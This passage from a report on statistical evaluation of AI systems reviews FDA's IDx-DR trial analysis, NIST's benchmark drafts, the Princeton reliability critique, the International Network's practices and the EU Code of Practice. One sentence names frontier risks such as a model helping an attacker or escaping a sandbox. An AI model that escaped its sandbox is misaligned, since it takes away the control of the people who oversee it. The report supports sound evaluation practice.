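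The trial tested sensitivity against a lower limit p₀ of 75% and specificity against one of 77.5%. For each measure, the null hypothesis was that the true value p lies below p₀. The trial succeeded only if it rejected both null hypotheses, each with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. This amounts to requiring the lower end of each 95% interval to lie above p₀, and both did so easily. The higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, were the alternative hypotheses, the accuracies at which the trial was meant to have a good chance of success.

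The planned sample sizes confirm this reading. The usual formula for testing a proportion against a limit is

n = (z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)))²/(p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ is the accuracy assumed in planning and z_α is 1.96. With 75% and 85%, and 85% power (z_β = 1.04), it gives 149 patients with the disease. With 77.5% and 82.5%, and 90% power (z_β = 1.28), it gives 682 patients without it. Those are exactly the numbers that Abràmoff and colleagues planned for.

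This difference affects what FDA's authorisation certifies. With 198 diseased patients, the system could have passed with about 161 detections, or 81%, but it would have needed 179 to show that its sensitivity exceeds 85%. With a flat prior, the result gives about an 80% probability that the true sensitivity is above 85%, which is encouraging but well short of the usual standard. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need roughly 2,260 diseased patients to have an 85% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%.

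FDA had ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, but not 82%. Its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces, could easily mislead readers about this because it calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds".

Because a system must succeed on both measures, one that falls short on either has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary. But the requirement also makes it harder for good systems to pass: one that exactly matched the planning assumptions would pass both tests only about 77% of the time (0.85 × 0.90).

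### Recruitment and missing patients

Partway through the trial, investigators began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough disease. These patients made up 101 of the 198 with disease. FDA's summary describes the 87.2% sensitivity as corrected for this change, but Abràmoff and colleagues planned no such correction for sensitivity. The figure equals 173.5/199, which comes from adding half a patient to each outcome (detected or missed), a standard small-sample adjustment.

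If patients with high blood sugar tend to have more severe disease, which is easier to spot, the trial overstates the software's sensitivity for ordinary patients. The effect is probably modest, because the software found 136 of the 160 patients with less severe disease (85%), compared with 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight.

Missing patients are a bigger concern. The main analysis excluded 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial because the experts could not grade their images or the software could not use them. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between these patients and the rest. But Black patients made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the analysed one, and comparing those two shares directly gives a p-value of about 0.001.

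As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 patients without a reference grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a published interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, still above the 75% limit. That interval looks too narrow. Even if all 40 had the disease, there would be only 238 diseased patients, and the Wilson interval would start at about 75.2%. The software barely passes under this extreme assumption.

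A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a more demanding reference standard, less experienced photographers and less selective recruitment. The gap strongly supports testing a system where people will use it.

### What FDA weighed besides the test

After the device passed the trial, FDA still had to judge that its probable benefits outweighed its probable risks. The agency reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch a missed case, and that a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that the patient should have anyway. The same 13% miss rate might be unacceptable for a disease that kills within days.

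FDA also looked at consistency in a separate study, in which operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 patients, every usable result was the same, and for the other patient, one result in ten differed. Nearly all the random error in the trial therefore comes from which patients are in the sample.

The authorisation created a category for similar products, whose makers must report a confidence interval for every performance measure and may not treat several images from one patient as independent without justification. They must also report *predictive values*, which doctors can use to judge how far to trust a result. In the trial, 73% of the patients whom the software flagged had the disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, that figure would be about 48% at the same sensitivity and specificity.

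Acceptance criteria can differ between products. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* page lists criteria of more than 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for a rival system that FDA cleared in 2022. The system's observed sensitivity was 93% and its specificity was 91%. Before comparing this system with IDx-DR, a buyer would need to know whether each product's criteria apply to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval.

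### What FDA asks for now

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) turns much of this practice into general advice. It is still a draft and not binding. In October 2026, FDA listed finalising it among its top priorities for the coming fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

In the draft, FDA asks developers to state their hypotheses and success criteria before the study, give clinical reasons for the criteria, and justify the sample size. The main analysis should normally use 95% intervals, because relying on the estimate alone is "not generally acceptable". Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and developers should not adjust the model after seeing the test results.

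The FDA also wants results broken down by sex, age, race, disease severity, site and equipment. These subgroups need enough patients for a statistical test only if the developer makes a specific claim about them. Without enough patients, a breakdown can prove little. For example, the IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity. But if Black patients had the disease as often as other patients, only about 56 of the 198 diseased patients were Black, and the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if the gap was about 15 percentage points or more.

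The draft also covers software that rejects poor images, since a system can look more accurate by rejecting hard cases. FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the system had failed on every rejected case. IDx-DR would still pass, although counting the ten patients who had the disease and unusable images as missed lowers its sensitivity to 83%, with an interval of about 78% to 88%. This count is harsh, because doctors following the label would retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

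Models also change after approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on planning for such changes. Fox's *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*, which covers an earlier version, reports that a developer can agree on planned changes with FDA and then make them without a new submission. The draft guidance adds that a model's accuracy can drift even when its software stays the same, for example because the patients change, and recommends monitoring accuracy during use.

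Changes to IDx-DR have been tested in two ways. For version 2.3, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* page reports a new analysis of the original trial's data, which gave a sensitivity of 87.7%. Reusing the same patients costs little and allows a paired comparison with the old version, but it gets riskier each time because developers who know the earlier results can tune the software to them, even unintentionally. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study, which the company ran at eight practices to test a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. New patients were the right choice for that test because old photographs can't show how well staff will handle a new camera.

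### What a general-purpose model lacks

The FDA could certify IDx-DR because the software had a defined patient population and a fixed use, and its accuracy could be measured. The patients were adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The software answered one question about four photographs from one type of camera, and experts could determine the correct answer from better images.

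A general-purpose model has no defined population of requests, and what people ask changes as they find new uses. It also has no fixed use, since the same model may write software and discuss a patient's symptoms. Its output can be checked against a correct answer for some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, but often not for advice or long reports.

FDA doubts that its usual methods will work for such systems even within medicine. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Digital Health Insights quotes its warning that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for such devices. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical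 device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is also no precedent to learn from.

FDA has proposed a "competency-based approach", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. It resembles how a medical board assesses a doctor. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* explains that the developer would first test the system on benchmarks and then confirm the results in a clinical setting, with monitoring after release. The analogy is imperfect because AI systems have less even abilities than people, as CAISI's scores for DeepSeek showed. A doctor who answers a sample of exam questions well usually knows the rest too, but an AI system's pass on one set of tasks is weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

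The proposal has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an error would do, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

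### Should other evaluators copy the template?

The argument for copying this approach is that its most valuable parts aren't specific to eye care. Any developer could write down a limit and an error rate before testing, have an outsider lock the model and hold the results, and use graders who don't know which system they are grading. None of this requires new statistics. These steps would also have prevented part of the dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research, because some of that dispute comes from not knowing which rule applied.

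The argument against this approach is that a pass means little without a defined use. Suppose a regulator listed twenty uses of a general-purpose model and required it to pass a separate test for each. With 90% power per test and independent results, a model good enough for all twenty would pass every test only 12% of the time. The regulator could fix this with larger tests. For limits like those on IDx-DR's sensitivity, raising the chance of passing all twenty to 90% takes about 311 cases per use instead of 171, or about 6,200 in total, which is expensive but feasible. But larger samples can't show whether the model is good enough for a use that nobody listed.

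Time is another obstacle. IDx-DR's trial took about seven months to enrol its patients, and the FDA took three more months to decide. Frontier developers now often replace a model in less time than that.

The template therefore fits particular uses of a model much better than the model itself. FDA's discussion paper takes the same position on general-purpose models inside medical devices. A developer could file information about its model with FDA, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

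Approving uses one by one would still miss the risks that most concern frontier developers, such as a model helping an attacker or escaping from a sandbox, because these failures happen outside any approved use.

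## What government guidance tells evaluators to do

The FDA can insist on a limit and an interval because companies need its permission to sell a medical device. Most AI systems don't need such permission, and most official guidance on testing them is voluntary. Governments increasingly agree that evaluators should test enough items, repeat the trials and report the uncertainty, but they give much less help with deciding whether a result is good enough.

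### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

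According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors for analysis. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the reasoning. The draft names two sources of variation that add together: the randomness in a model's answers and the hypothetical draw of test items from a larger population. These are the within-item and between-item parts of Miller's formula. An evaluator has to decide which to count, and NIST's later report, AI 800-3, explains how that choice depends on the claim.

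NIST also warns in the draft that prompt format and the test environment "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the analysis leaves out. This is one reason it advises evaluators to qualify their claims. If a model gets 80% on 200 science questions with one prompt, the evaluator could claim that the model answers between about 74% and 86% of similar questions correctly with that prompt. The result would not support a claim that the model reasons like a scientist, or even that it would score the same with another prompt.

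NIST also suggests publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Readers could use the item-level results to calculate paired differences themselves.

Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's list of announcements still showed no final version. CAISI, the centre that wrote the draft, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has started on other topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about *uplift*, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something. Uplift studies usually sample people, who are harder to add than benchmark questions. With 30 participants in each group, a study would detect a rise in the success rate from 20%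 to 40% only about four times in ten.

Buyers can still give voluntary guidance some force. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. Private buyers can also require practices from the draft in their contracts.

### The Princeton researchers' objection

The Princeton University researchers welcomed the draft but objected that it concentrates on average accuracy, which can hide unreliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents frequently got different results on the same task under identical conditions. They often handled technical faults such as timeouts well but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most agents also could not predict which tasks they would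 get wrong.

Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old, so the gap between the two may have changed.

The objection matters in practice because two agents with the same accuracy can need different handling. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but this doesn't work if the failures change from run to run.

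An evaluator who follows NIST's draft and runs several trials per item already has the data to tell these agents apart, so the dispute is mainly about emphasis. NIST treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want it to be a basic requirement that evaluators repeat runs and report the variation on each task.

Five runs per task are enough to estimate an agent's consistency across a whole benchmark, but not on any single task. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of solving it in all five runs.

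The researchers go too far in calling reliability independent of capability. An agent that is right 98% of the time on average can fail at least once in five runs on at most 10% of the tasks, while an agent that solves every task 70% of the time will fail at least once on about 83% of them. High accuracy therefore limits how inconsistent an agent can be on a given benchmark. The better reasons for measuring reliability separately are that an accurate agent can still handle reworded requests badly, and that its remaining failures can still do a lot of damage.

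They asked NIST for several additions besides repeated runs:

- tests with reworded prompts, altered data formats and simulated technical faults
- a comparison of agents' stated confidence with their actual results
- reports on the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, as well as the average
- a distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first and inadequate for the second

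Measuring whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy requires a benchmark with unusually few grading errors. Suppose an agent says it is 95% confident and is right 95% of the time, but 10% of the answer keys wrongly reject correct answers. Its measured accuracy is then about 86%, so it looks overconfident by about 9 points. If a second agent loses a similar amount, the errors mostly cancel when comparing the two agents' accuracy, but both still look overconfident. The researchers saw this kind of effect on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, where predictability scores improved for almost all agents after they removed tasks with known grading errors.

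The comment also recommends borrowing from aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target that depends on how serious its failure would be. This would be a decision rule, and applying it would require far more data than the Princeton study's five runs per task. For a limit of one serious failure in 1,000 attempts, the rule of three requires about 3,000 independent attempts with no serious failures. Five runs on 100 tasks give only 500 attempts, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

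The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also points out this gap. It asks NIST to address evaluations for certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly use the results.

### The International Network's best practices

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes how the members drew up a first list of agreed practices after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network published a fuller version, its *Best Practice* on automated evaluation, in July 2026.

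The Network wrote this guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It builds on NIST's draft and is not binding. It mostly covers automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how a model tends to behave, although many release decisions depend on them.

The Network advises evaluators to use power analysis where possible when choosing the size of a test, and to run several trials per item. It gives no formula, target power or minimum number of trials. That is reasonable for a short general guide, since the right number depends on the smallest difference that matters. But a new evaluator would need Miller's paper or something like it to follow the advice. The Network also doesn't say what an evaluator with little money should do first. The cost comparison by Zhou and colleagues gives one answer for programming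 problems by showing how many repeated runs are worth paying for before adding a new problem.

The Network also tells evaluators to state how they combine several trials on one item, because this changes what the score measures. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each item on any one trial, and the evaluator runs five:

| Scoring rule for five trials | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the trials | 70% |
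| At least one success ("pass@5") | 99.8% |
| The majority succeed | 84% |
| All five succeed | 17% |

Pass@5 is the relevant measure for an evaluator worried about attackers, because attackers can try again after a failure. For a company that wants an agent to process refunds without supervision, the last row is more relevant.

### Separate data for tuning and reporting

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The Network warns that doing this on the same items that produce the reported score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

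This removes a bias but reduces precision. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final set would have 40 to 59. For a model that scores 90%, the 95% margin of error would be 8 to 9 points, compared with 4 for the full benchmark. If the evaluator instead tried ten equally good prompts on all 198 questions and reported the best score, that score would be about 2.3 points too high on average, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the scores from different prompts.

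With ten prompts, correcting the bias adds more error than it removes, at least when the evaluator wants a single model's score. But the bias always inflates the score, grows as the evaluator tries more prompts, and can distort a comparison if one model gets more tuning than the other. A confidence interval does not reveal it.

The Network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so an evaluator could tune the prompt on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score. On a small benchmark, cross-validation is a good alternative. The evaluator tunes the prompt on four fifths of the items, scores the remaining fifth, and rotates until every item has been scored once with a prompt chosen without using that item.

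A provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example one compressed to save memory. To catch this, the Network advises using the exploration set to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, but the set is too small for this check. With five items, a model that should score 90% will get at least four right 92% of the time, and a degraded version that scores 70% will do so 53% of the time. The tuning set is large enough to show a drop of that size.

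### Machine graders and uncertainty

When a language model grades the answers, the Network asks evaluators to check the model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges, measuring how often they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference, which corrects machine grades using a small human-graded sample.

The guidance does not give a size for the human-graded sample. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 answers, the 95% interval for its agreement rate is 83% to 94%. The agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. The judge's pass rate is about right if the ten disagreements split evenly between passes and failures, but it is 10 points too high if the judge passed all ten answers and people failed them. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of disagreement separately.

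Every result should come with a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error, a confidence interval or a credible interval. The Network covers this in one sentence, in its list of common problems, and does not ask evaluators to state whether the interval covers only the items tested or similar items too. A "±2" in a report that follows the Network's advice could therefore mean either. In NIST's examples of benchmark and generalized accuracy, the interval that covers similar items can be several times as wide as the one that covers only the items tested.

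The advice also omits paired tests, although the Network lists comparing models as a possible reason for an evaluation. Evaluators could add these tests without collecting more data, since they already have both models' results on the same items. The advice refers to hierarchical models only in a bibliography entry for HiBayES. This omission is easier to defend because hierarchical models take more skill to use and often change the results little on a large benchmark.

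The Network leaves how to interpret results out of scope. An evaluator can follow every step and still have only a careful estimate, with no guidance on whether a developer should release the model or a company should buy it. The glossary describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their methods and objectives before collecting data, as best practice. Evaluators could add a decision rule at that stage, as the FDA expects device makers to do.

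### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models could pose *systemic risks*, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act presumes that a model could pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", in the Network's summary. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the test itself, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. The Code links internal validity to large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power, but sets no minimum for any of them.

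The mention of power is valuable because a significance test can easily miss a real increase in risk when the sample is small. Suppose a company tests an old and a new model on separate sets of 50 dangerous tasks, and the true success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. The test would miss this increase about 70% of the time, and the company could then truthfully report that it found no significant increase in dangerous capability. If it also reported the power, regulators could see that the test was likely to miss an increase of this size.

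Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce the risks. A company that signs the Code and follows it can use it to show that it meets these duties. A company that does not sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, has to show that it complies in some other way.

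The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information and evaluate models itself.

The Code also requires signatories to define in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must use measurable levels of risk and include a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, and they may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company chooses its own levels and margin, and the Code does not tie the margin to a confidence interval. A company could therefore add a small margin to its best estimate instead of using the upper end of the interval, which leaves the same ambiguity as Anthropic's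 threshold for AI research. The Commission could question a small margin, but it could not cite a number in the Code.

### Singapore's starter kit and NIST's blind tests

A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to test the finished application more than the model. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The Network refers its readers to the kit for more detail on how to choose metrics, how many trials to run and whether to grade with language models or fixed rules.

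The choice of metric also affects how many cases a test needs. In the Network's example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants may care most about *recall*, the share of strong candidates that the system finds, or *precision*, the share of its picks who are strong. Suppose a system screens 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are strong, and picks 60 people, including 45 of the strong ones. Its recall is 90%, but that figure is based on only 50 of the 1,000 applicants, so the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%. Its precision is 75%, based on the 60 picks, with an interval of about 63% to 84%.

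NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program addresses contamination by keeping the test questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST announced the program on 27 July 2026, with plans to begin testing that summer and expand the program in four phases. It first covers models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Developers can volunteer their models, and researchers can contribute datasets on which NIST will test leading models.

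The second option is especially useful for organisations choosing a model for specialised work. A genomics laboratory could learn how well several models solve problems like its own without showing those problems to the developers. If the laboratory draws the problems at random from its past work, the result also comes close to the generalized accuracy that a buyer needs to know.

Keeping questions secret does not reduce sampling error or stop a developer from submitting many versions and publicising the best, as companies did on Arena. Any blind test therefore needs a limit on submissions or a record of all of them. NIST cautions that the program's first results come from few datasets and should not be taken to predict performance in all real applications, and that publishing a result does not mean the government endorses the product.

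### Who recommends which methods, and who sets a rule

Other official guidance says little more about how to make decisions. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for designing custom assessments of AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents the method as a flexible framework for organisations with different goals, not as a pass-or-fail standard.

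The White House may have adopted more definite criteria, but outsiders cannot check. On 3 August 2026 it announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The journalist Sherri Wang reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Although keeping the questions secret protects a test, outsiders cannot judge how much a passing result means unless they know the pass mark.

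The table compares the main documents, including AI 800-3 and FDA's draft guidance on AI in medical devices. FDA's draft comes closest to a complete rule, but the developer still proposes the limit, and FDA judges whether it is strict enough for the medical use.

| Document | Statistical methods | From result to decision | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | intervals or standard errors; number of trials weighed against cost | qualified claims about the result | voluntary |
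| NIST AI 800-3 | intervals for a stated kind of accuracy; repeated trials; a hierarchical model (GLMM) as one option | no rule | voluntary |
| International Network | intervals or standard errors; power analysis where possible; repeated trials | out of scope | voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | adequate samples, significance and power, without figures | each company sets its own criteria and safety margin in advance | voluntary to sign; a way to meet binding duties |
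| FDA draft on AI devices | 95% intervals; a justified sample size | success criteria set before the study, which FDA then reviews | not binding, but devices need FDA's permission |
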